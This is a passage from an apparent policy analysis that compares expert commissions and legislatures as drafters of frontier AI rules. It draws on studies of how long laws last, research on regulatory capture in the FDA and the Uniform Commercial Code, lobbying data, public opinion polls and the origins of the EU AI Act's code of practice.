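Political scientists have also studied the lifespans of laws directly, using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use for patients. It estimates the chance that a law will end or change in a given year, provided that it has lasted until then. It can include laws still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown. Leaving them out would make laws look shorter-lived than they are.

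Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan (2008) followed major American laws from the 1950s onward and recorded when Congress amended them. Laws passed under divided government, when no single party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, were more likely to be amended later. A likely reason is that each party accepts clauses it dislikes and tries to change them when it can.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied when federal domestic programs end, using those Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They found that programs end more often than people assume. A program is more likely to end as the balance between the parties in Congress shifts from what it was when the program began.

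Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton (2009) collected national constitutions written since 1789. They estimated that a constitution typically lasts about 19 years and that only about one in five lasts 50. Constitutions lasted longer if a wide range of groups took part in making them, if they were easy to amend, and if they were detailed. The last finding counts against Portalis's defense of general principles. Detail may help because each group that wins a specific clause has a reason to defend the document. But countries where politicians can agree on a detailed text may also be more stable to begin with.

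None of these researchers recorded whether experts or politicians drafted the laws. Their results still matter for the choice because they show how much a law's lifespan depends on the politics around it. A comparison of expert and legislative drafts should cover laws passed under similar conditions, because otherwise differences in how long the laws last may only reflect which party won the next election.

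Maltzman and Shipan count an amendment as the end of a law's original form, whereas Elkins et al. find that the ability to amend a constitution helps it last. The second view fits frontier AI better, because as training runs grow, a compute threshold becomes less useful each year unless it is amended.

### The first AI rules

Few AI rules are old enough to study in this way, and the best-known early ones changed quickly.

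| Rule | Who wrote it | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | White House staff | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado's AI Act | State legislators | Signed in May 2024 | Legislators delayed it in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission officials, then the Parliament and member states | In force from August 2024 | An amendment took effect in July 2026 |

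Trump revoked the executive order on the first day of his second term. This fits the finding by Berry and his co-authors that a change of party endangers programs, but an order is much more fragile than a program in statute because one president can cancel what another signed. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation for reporting on large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when the order was revoked.

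Colorado's Act covers AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending, so most of it has little to do with frontier models. Its main author in the Senate was Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on changes, and in a special session they delayed its start from February to June 2026, before any company had to comply.

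European Commission officials drafted the AI Act after hearing from an advisory group of 52 experts, and published their proposal in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states then rewrote much of it and added the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through its Digital Omnibus package. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for most high-risk systems would have begun. It postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, the National Law Review reported. It also banned AI apps that make fake nude images.

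The Act leaves much of the detail for high-risk systems to specialist committees at European standards bodies, and one reason for the delay was that they missed their deadline. So the postponement counts against both the politicians who set an unrealistic timetable and the experts who were writing the standards.

Three cases can't support much of a conclusion. Even if they were a random sample of AI rules, three changes out of three would be consistent with a true rate of change as low as 37%, since that rate produces three in a row about one time in twenty. They aren't random, though, because rules become well-known examples of instability by being changed. The changes also differ in extent, since the American order was revoked entirely, while the European Act was delayed but kept its structure and compute threshold.

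The larger gap is that no independent commission drafted any of the three. White House staff, state legislators and European officials wrote them, so there is no expert-drafted AI statute to compare them with. A fair comparison needs at least one such law that has been in force through a change of government.

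## Studies of capture in expert bodies and in legislatures

AI law does not yet allow a comparison of expert bodies and legislatures, but both have long records in other industries, which researchers have studied for evidence of capture. The economist George Stigler thought capture was the normal outcome, writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). The article argues that the risk is higher where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, which describes frontier AI well.

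### The routes to influence

Companies can usually influence an expert body without bribery, because most of the people qualified to serve on it have worked for the industry, advise it or hope to do so. Their research may also depend on the industry's money or, with AI, on its models and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) objects that a 2024 paper calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose some of its authors' industry ties. Such ties don't make an argument wrong, but legislators who take the advice should know about them. Experts also depend on companies for facts, so a company can influence them by choosing which tests to run and which results to publish.

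Legislators depend on companies for facts too, and they need money to win elections and have little time for any one subject. A company can donate to their campaigns, lobby them or give them a finished bill. For a 2024 paper, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, which can affect both commissions and legislatures, and ten mentioned influence through universities.

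### Banks, sellers and the Uniform Commercial Code

Schwartz and Scott expected a dominant interest group to produce precise rules and competing groups to produce vague rules or deadlock. They drew much of their evidence from the Uniform Commercial Code. In 1990 its two sponsors, the American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, revised its rules on checks and bank deposits. The new rules were mostly precise, which Schwartz and Scott attributed to the banks. Edward Rubin, a law professor who had chaired an American Bar Association subcommittee on the revision, also thought the banks had dominated. Rapson (1994), in *Who is Looking out for the Public Interest*, recounts that Rubin resigned and later called the episode "a disgrace". Rapson, a senior lawyer at a finance company who had sat on the drafting committee, answered by pointing to changes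 that helped customers. For example, the revision widened the duty of good faith from honesty to fair dealing, and could make a bank liable for carelessly letting a fraudster open an account.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rubin's resignation letter praised the drafting committee and objected to its mission. By his account, the banks and the Conference had agreed beforehand that the revision would not change the balance between banks and consumers. If so, the banks had prevailed before drafting began, and fair-minded drafters could do little about it. Rubin also called the text "superbly drafted", so a text can serve one industry and still be technically excellent. Anyone judging an AI commission should read its terms of reference as closely as its draft.

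Some state legislatures resisted the revision. Consumer lobbyists in California used Rubin's objections to win several amendments, according to *Modeling UCC Drafting* (Overby, 1996). New York had still not adopted the revision by 2014 (Law Journal Newsletters, 2014), though its reasons may have had little to do with consumers. In *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* (1997), Rubin concluded that the supposedly neutral experts had been more one-sided than most state legislatures, where consumers at least had a voice.

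Overby doesn't think the drafters did anything improper. The Conference's policy was to avoid subjects on which the states were deeply divided, and consumer protection was one of them. Only 3% of its 322 commissioners in the early 1990s worked in business or as in-house lawyers, while 49% were lawyers in private practice and 25% were state officials. But Rubin's complaint was about lawyers who had come to think like their clients, and that could apply to the lawyers in private practice.

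All of this happened before Schwartz and Scott published their theory, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The revision of Article 2, on sales of goods, is a better test. According to *The Rise and Fall of Article 2* (Scott 2002), Schwartz and Scott presented their paper at a conference in January 1994, where the revision's two chief drafters strongly disputed the forecast. Industry and consumer groups then blocked each other's proposals. The sponsors cut the project down to modest amendments, and both chief drafters resigned in protest. The Institute approved the amendments in May 2001. That August the Conference rejected them by 89 votes to 53, after software companies had objected to the article's scope. The Conference passed a milder version in 2002, but the sponsors withdrew the amendments in 2011 because no state had adopted them.

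Scott was testing his own theory, and his account contains a rival explanation. Many businesses had stopped relying on Article 2 and were using private arbitration and standard contracts, so few people outside the process cared whether the revision passed. The theory also doesn't explain why two bodies with similar procedures reached opposite results on nearly the same text.

Other critics challenged the theory's assumptions. Frisch and Alces (1996), in *On the U.C.C. Revision Process*, replied to an earlier article by Scott on secured loans. They saw no evidence that drafters who favored revision were representing interest groups, since those drafters may simply have wanted better law, and they doubted that elected legislatures were any better informed. Mooney, in *Modeling the Uniform Law "Process"*, largely agrees with them. In *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz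 answered that no critic had a theory that predicted as much. His own had also correctly predicted that the revised rules on secured loans, where lenders dominated, would be mostly precise. But the theory's successes come from a handful of cases that its proponents chose, so they are weak evidence of how often expert bodies serve an industry.

Scott thinks expert drafting works when the same party may be a buyer in one deal and a seller in the next, because everyone then has a reason to want fair rules. AI developers and the people their models might harm don't switch roles in this way. By Scott's reasoning, an expert body that needs the agreement of every organized interest is poorly suited to drafting rules for frontier AI.

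### How drug advisers vote

Expert panels that vote in public allow a more direct test of capture. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether it should approve particular drugs. Members declare their financial ties, and transcripts record how they voted. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency followed its advisers in most cases from 2010 to 2021. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than the panel to favor approval.

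*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, in the Journal of the American Medical Association, covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. Voters declared a financial tie in 28% of their appearances. At the 23 meetings where the panel was divided and at least one voter had a tie, voters with ties were 10% more likely than their colleagues to favor the drug (95% confidence interval 3% to 17%). A typical panel had about 13 voters, three or four of them with ties. If half of the members without ties favored a drug, those with ties would together add about a fifth of a vote more in its favor than the same number of members without ties. Excluding voters with ties would have changed the margin at most meetings, but it would not have changed any result.

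Members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to support the drug, while ties to the maker itself had no clear effect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if members simply voted for whoever paid them. But only 11 meetings provided evidence on ties to the maker, too few to rule out a sizable effect.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It reports odds ratios, which are hard to interpret, so the last column below converts them into the chance of a favorable vote on a drug that members without ties support half the time.

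| Member's financial tie | Odds ratio | Chance of a favorable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

On these figures, depending on one company matters much more than working with the industry in general. An AI commission could, for example, accept an academic who has consulted for several developers but not one who has advised only OpenAI.

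The results still don't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies hire people who know the subject and probably prefer those who already think well of their products. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out that ties may go along with expertise, so comparing members with and without ties may pick up a difference in knowledge. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that expertise predicted votes better than ties did. They found a weak link between conflicts and voting for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval.

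Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds "Conflicts of Interest" Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee Votes* (2015) describes research in which committees with members who had conflicts of interest were more likely to agree with the FDA's final decision. This is only modest reassurance, because the FDA sees the committee's vote before it decides and may be influenced by the same companies.

A small average bias can also obscure a large one in the most important meetings. In 2005 a panel considered three painkillers that appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three off the market. An AI commission might make few decisions this important, so a small average bias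 is only slightly reassuring.

The evidence of bias is stronger for public speakers than for committee members. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results on whether members' financial ties were associated with their votes. But public speakers with financial ties were consistently more favorable to the drug, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

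### Seats in Brussels and Basel

The expert group that advised the European Commission before it drafted the AI Act dates from 2018. In *Innovation or irrelevance*, the Dutch campaign group SOMO counts 37 of the expert group's 56 members as representatives of the technology industry. The Commission usually gives the group's size as 52. SOMO says nine of the academic and civil-society members had funding ties to big technology companies, which leaves ten members with neither connection. It blames the industry-linked majority for the Act's reliance on industry-dominated standards bodies to work out the details.

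The head count shows who had access, but it is weaker evidence that this access shaped the rules. The EU has used technical standards to regulate products since the 1980s, so officials might well have chosen the same approach with a different group. The industry also lost on important points. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict binding rules for general-purpose models after heavy lobbying, but the final Act contains binding rules. Critics later made a similar complaint about companies' access to the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

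In a 2012 article, the political scientist Kevin Young examined the same question for the Basel II rules on bank capital. Banks had close and repeated access to the regulators who wrote the rules, but he found that they often failed to get what they wanted, so counting meetings alone would have overstated their influence.

### Bills that legislators copy

Interest groups can write a legislator's entire bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to write model bills, which the legislators then introduce in their own states. Companies pay between $7,000 and $25,000 a year to belong, and legislators pay $50 (Hertel-Fernandez 2014, *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*). In practice, company members can veto drafts that most of the legislators support.

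In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published the largest count of bills copied from model legislation. Reporters compared nearly a million bills from eight years with known models and found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copied. More than 2,100 of these became law, and more than 4,000 benefited industry. Twelve states passed one model, the Asbestos Transparency Act, which made it harder for people with asbestos-related cancer to sue.

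The count of copied bills misses bills that borrow an idea but reword it. It also includes copies of harmless model bills, such as ones that made voting easier for members of the military. About a fifth of the copied bills passed, but this doesn't show that copying helped them, because many of their sponsors would have backed something similar anyway.

Half of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters questioned knew their bill came from a model. A Pennsylvania representative was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills. The memos asking for his support hadn't included the text or named its author. Cross and Gluck see nonpartisan drafting offices as a protection against interest groups, but Pennsylvania's office told the reporters it often copies from model bills itself. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the drafters a think tank's bill with instructions to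 draft it "as stated".

Hertel-Fernandez used leaked ALEC documents and a survey of state legislators, both from 1995, to study which legislatures copy bills most. States were more likely to enact ALEC's bills when their legislators had fewer resources and spent less of their time on policy. States with conservative governments also enacted more of them.

Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared the texts of nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread among the states between 1982 and 2014. They scored pairs of texts by cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words in the same proportions. Legislatures with shorter sessions, lower pay and smaller staffs copied more from states that had acted earlier. Staff budgets seemed to matter most, although that result was not conclusive.

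This study measures copying between states, and only some of the 12 policies began with an interest group's model. Copying can be sensible, since a small legislature may get a better law from another state's text than by writing its own. But it can also spread errors. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute, a mistake legislators had copied from an ALEC model. If the pattern holds for AI, companies will most easily influence legislatures that have no staff who understand the subject. Congress and California have more such staff than most legislatures.

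Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, looked for less obvious borrowing. Their software compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches to infer which members were close to which groups. They checked the results against retweets and published meetings. The method would rank a real link above a false one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a member may sound like a lobby group because they already agreed with it, so the similarity doesn't show who persuaded whom.

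### What AI companies spend

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO. Meta reported spending about $26 million on US federal lobbying that year, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover many subjects besides AI.

Election spending is larger. The political committee Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want light national rules instead of separate state laws. Meta funded its own committees for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favors stronger safeguards. These figures predate the main part of the 2026 campaign, so they understate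 the final totals.

Research on other industries suggests that money buys access more reliably than it buys votes. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group revealed that the supporters were donors. Kalla and Broockman assigned the wording at random, so the difference can be attributed to the mention of donations. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of donations and legislators' votes, and most of the estimates showed no clear effect. Studies of votes may miss some of donors' influence, however, because a company can gain more from a changed definition that legislators never vote on separately.

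Companies lobbied hard against the EU's two 2022 laws on large online platforms. Both passed, but legislators dropped a full ban on advertising that relies on tracking people online. That harmed the public only if the ban was a good idea. Companies sometimes know that a rule won't work, and a legislature that ignored them would then write worse law. Studies of capture can show that a text moved toward what a company wanted, but showing whether the public lost by it takes separate evidence about how the rule works.

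### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard is disclosure. In January 2002 the FDA began requiring advisers to reveal more about their ties, including the amounts in dollar ranges. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* found that compliance was close to 100%, but the number of members who had conflicts or stood aside changed little. For members' ties to competing companies, the share in which the company was named fell from 54% to 1%, because the new rules didn't require members to name it.

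Several of the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed suggest that conflicts of interest among members of FDA advisory panels became less common after Congress tightened the law in 2007. But Cooper and Golec found that when Congress effectively excluded conflicted members, the panels' average expertise fell sharply and their votes to approve drugs rose.

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise federal agencies to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". It also requires them to meet in public and keep open records, with some exceptions. Agencies decide what counts as balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce the requirement. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies were appointing experts as "representatives" of an interest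 group, a status that exempts them from conflict-of-interest reviews. The open-records rules probably do more good, because researchers could not study the drug panels without them.

Adding consumer and patient representatives to an expert panel can bring in less visible industry ties. FDA panels include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Meeting records often didn't mention the connection. The study did not test whether these members voted differently. An AI commission that reserves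 seats for civil society should therefore ask who funds the organizations its members come from.

Publishing drafts lets outsiders catch mistakes, as German tenants did with the lease rule in the first draft of the civil code. But companies are better placed to respond. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 public comments on them. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters asked for, but not in the direction other commenters did. This may be because businesses sent better information, or just more of it.

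Comments can also give a false impression of who is behind them. During the European debate over platform rules, the Connected Commerce Council sent legislators voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. SOMO reports that Google funded the council's EU work and that most of the businesses journalists contacted did not remember signing. The council says it discloses its partnership with Google. *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, reports that many of the public speakers who urged approval of a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug at an FDA hearing had taken money from the company or belonged to groups in a coalition that campaigned for the drug.

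A hard question for frontier AI is whether to bar everyone with industry ties from expert commissions. One FDA panel considered the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. McComas et al. (2005) found that FDA advisers seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by colleagues with minor conflicts. Advisers have an interest in saying so, but the problem they describe is worse in AI, because few people have trained a frontier model without working for one of a handful of developers, while thousands of cardiologists have never worked for a particular drug company.

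A commission could let company scientists testify in public without a vote, and give votes to people who don't depend on any single developer. This would keep most of the scientists' information while removing the ties that the drug studies found most worrying. But those studies found the strongest bias in testimony, so the commission would also need staff who can run their own tests on the models.

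## Surveys and experiments: whom the public wants to write the rules

A commission that is independent of industry could still fail if the public won't accept rules from people it never elected. Polls are the most direct evidence on that risk. US polls suggest that people trust experts on AI more than politicians, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

### Who should regulate AI

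Navigator Research asked Americans to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fathom's spring 2026 survey, *AI Governance*, measured how many Americans trusted each body to govern AI. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025).

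| Answer | Among the three most trusted (October 2026) | Trusted to govern AI (spring 2026) | Should regulate AI (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 48% | 71% | – |
| Federal agencies | 33% (a new AI agency) | 51% | – |
| Technology companies | 21% | 61% | 28% |
| Elected officials | – | 37% | Congress 24%, president 11% |
| State governments | – | – | 26% |
| None | 17% | – | About 10% |

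A dash means the published summary gives no figure. Experts lead in every survey where they appear, and elected officials came last in the spring survey. Industry's four-point lead over Congress in the Fox News poll is within the poll's sampling error. That poll also split elected government into three answers, Congress, the states and the president, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

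The three polls' results differ most on companies. Many people who say they trust technology companies apparently would not put them among their top three. Trust also seems to drop when the question is about company leaders. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults from September, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. It also found that 86% favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

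Many people are also suspicious of rules that companies propose for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 43% thought such proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9% mainly to protect the public. When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 16% the company.

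These findings don't establish that people want experts to write the law, because "regulate" and "govern" can mean drafting rules, testing models or punishing companies. The clearest public support is for having experts inspect AI systems. Gallup found majorities for testing by independent experts, as well as for government regulation and for companies working together on shared rules. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted independent reviewers to examine the most powerful systems before release.

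*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 survey in which the RAND Corporation, a research organization, asked 2,000 American adults whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a partnership, either among countries or between government and companies. The list did not include independent experts.

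### Changing the question

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of 1,330 adults wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and 15% wanted the states to. But Public Citizen, a campaign group, cites a May 2025 poll in which 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than "politicians in Congress". The polls were nine months apart and asked different people, but much of the difference is probably due to wording. Describing legislators as politicians is also likely to make an expert commission look better.

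British polls differ in a similar way. NatCen found that 58% of the public thought an independent regulator should be responsible for AI safety. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers in polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Approving of a regulator is easier than naming it as the body that should be responsible.

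Support for a policy also depends on the alternatives offered. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could instead choose data centers that met safety standards. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so it had a reason to show that standards are popular. Fathom found that 83% of Americans supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better. But respondents preferred international coordination to the United States keeping full control of its own AI by only 49% to 41%.

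Trust in "the government" also depends on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that more Democrats than Republicans now doubt the US government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. If trust in expert bodies appointed by a president shifts the same way, a commission could lose much of its support after an election even if its draft stayed the same.

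Individual opinions change too. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. On four questions about AI, the correlations between their first and second answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. In that time, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%. The second survey did not repeat the question about who should lead on regulation, but a third of people had no answer to it the first time.

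### Support for experts and distrust of politicians

Support for government by experts is much older than the debate about AI. In 2023 Pew asked people in 24 countries about a system in which experts, not elected officials, make the decisions. A median of 58% called it a good way to govern and 77% said the same of representative democracy, so many people evidently approve of both. In the same survey, a median of 74% thought elected officials didn't care what people like them think.

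Eri Bertsou and Giulia Pastorella (2017) found that Europeans who distrusted their political institutions were more likely to want experts to make decisions. Bertsou and Daniele Caramani (2022) used surveys in nine European democracies to distinguish people with technocratic attitudes from populists. Both groups dislike party politics, but populists want the people to decide, while technocratic citizens want experts to decide.

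An earlier American study suggests that some of this support has little to do with expertise. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported that almost a third of Americans thought the government would run better if independent experts made the decisions, and about as many said the same of successful business people. These respondents seemed to want decision-makers with nothing to gain. If so, conflicts of interest would be especially damaging to an AI commission, since its main attraction would be that its members are not politicians.

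Politicians have low public approval on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October poll in which 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought Congress was not taking the risks seriously enough, but still wanted the government to write new regulations. These voters object to how legislators have used their power, and a good law could address that complaint as well as a commission could.

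### When people dislike the decision

Poll respondents say who should decide before they know what the decision will be, whereas experiments can vary both the decider and the decision. The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people accept rulings that go against them if they think the process was fair. If he is right, the choice of drafter could make people more willing to accept an AI law they dislike.

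In many experiments, using both invented and real decisions, Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues (2019) found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but whether they liked the decision mattered far more. In an earlier experiment, Esaiasson, Mikael Gilljam and Mikael Persson (2012) had Swedish school classes make a real collective decision under different arrangements. Students saw the decision as most legitimate when they had taken part themselves. A whole country can't easily take part in writing rules for frontier AI, so neither an expert commission nor a legislature would get much of this benefit.

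Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the closest evidence on AI. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The researchers randomly and independently varied whether a proposal put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so they could measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

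People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. They chose proposals that put the government in charge only about 3 points more often than those that put companies in charge. If the two effects add together, the average respondent would prefer a safety-first scheme run by companies to an innovation-first scheme run by the government. Respondents preferred government in only four of the countries. Brazilians slightly preferred companies, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

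Who decides may matter more than 3 points suggest, because people can use the decision-maker's identity to guess the outcome. Liam Beiser-McGrath and three colleagues (2022) ran survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the UK on when people want to take decisions away from parliament. Respondents' support for giving those decisions to experts or citizens depended on how close each group's position was to their own. People seem to reason like the legislature in the delegation model, but they judge by their own preferences. An AI commission will therefore probably lose some support when it publishes a draft.

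High approval in a poll would not amount to consent. Sargent and colleagues borrow the phrase "consent of the governed" for their title, but poll respondents give up nothing by answering, and 2,000 of them can't agree to anything on behalf of everyone else. A poll also gives people no reason to respect a law they opposed, whereas Waldron thought an elected assembly's vote did. Respondents also judge "independent experts" without the names, employers and opinions that real commissioners have.

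### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly can get more than a quick answer from the public. Organizers select residents at random, usually to match the population in age, sex and education, and these members spend several weekends hearing evidence before they recommend a policy. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) found that the Americans most willing to take part in this kind of discussion were often those least likely to take part in ordinary party politics. So an assembly might reach some of the people who now tell pollsters they would rather have experts decide.

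Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record of changing the law. In 2004 an assembly of about 160 people in British Columbia designed a new voting system. Almost 58% of voters backed it in a referendum, but the government had required 60%. Ireland's assembly on abortion recommended a liberal law, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. French President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but ministers rejected or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

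Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) described invented decisions to 3,102 people in Belgium. Political support was higher when the government followed a citizens' panel than when politicians decided alone, and lowest when the government ignored the panel. A government unwilling to adopt most of a panel's proposals on AI would therefore do better not to convene one.

Taiwan held an assembly on AI in March 2024, after scammers flooded social media with fake advertisements, some using AI-generated videos of celebrities. The digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers, who met online in small groups. Large majorities supported making platforms verify who pays for advertisements and share the liability when victims lose money. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both measures. But people could see the harm every day, almost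 nobody defends scams, and the government already wanted to act, so the assembly may have done more to show that the public agreed than to shape the law.

Belgium's government gathered 60 randomly selected citizens for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe. The EU had agreed on the text of its AI Act the previous December, so their recommendations could affect only later policy.

Assemblies also depend on whoever chooses the witnesses, a complaint Smajdor made about the British dialogue on embryo research. Sixty people learning about AI over three weekends would struggle to write a definition of a critical safety incident. They could more plausibly decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one danger, and leave the drafting to others.

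### What specialists think

Specialists agree more about what companies should do than about how governments should make them do it. Jonas Schuett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that the leading developers should assess a model's risks before releasing it and let outsiders audit it. An expert commission could probably agree on duties like these quickly, but this is weak evidence that it would agree on thresholds or penalties, where the companies have more to lose.

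Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked how rules should be made in Europe. They used a Delphi survey, in which specialists answer several rounds of questionnaires with some feedback between rounds. They invited 203 people in 2024, and 29 took part, mostly academics, think-tank staff and EU policymakers, with very few from industry. Respondents thought greater citizen participation in AI governance was desirable but unlikely. Their pessimism is worth taking seriously because some of them work in the institutions that would have to set up such participation.

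Many panelists were also more worried about concentrated power and disinformation than about long-term threats to humanity's survival. In Quinnipiac's poll two years later, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two groups answered different questions in different places, and the technology advanced a lot in between, so the difference may mean little. But Lundgren and Tallberg found in a single survey that people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and preferred government control more strongly. Expert commissions recruit from this group, so their members may be somewhat less cautious than the public even if no company has influenced them.

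The Delphi panel agreed most strongly that the durability of AI rules will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce them than on technical detail or scope. If so, who drafts the rules matters less than who enforces them. The EU later postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, in part because technical standards were late, which partly supports the panel's view.

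## The European Union: a code for AI models written by thirteen experts

The EU's politicians wrote the duties for general-purpose AI models in a few broad sentences, and thirteen outside experts then worked out what companies should do to meet them. According to one of the thirteen, a law professor who co-chaired the work on copyright, the EU doesn't seem to have handed the drafting of any other rulebook to independent experts in this way. He has since described the process in detail, though he is judging his own work.

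### Why the Act needed a code

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model above the compute threshold, its provider must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how much risk may remain. Duties this broad remain applicable as the technology changes, but a company can't tell from them whether it has complied.

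The European Commission, the EU's executive, included none of this in its original proposal of 2021. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the member states wanted to extend the rules for high-risk systems to general-purpose ones, once the Commission adopted a further act. The Parliament preferred to put separate duties for "foundation models" into the law. Neither suggested a code of practice. The idea seems to come from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. They opposed "un-tested norms" for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" until European standards were ready.

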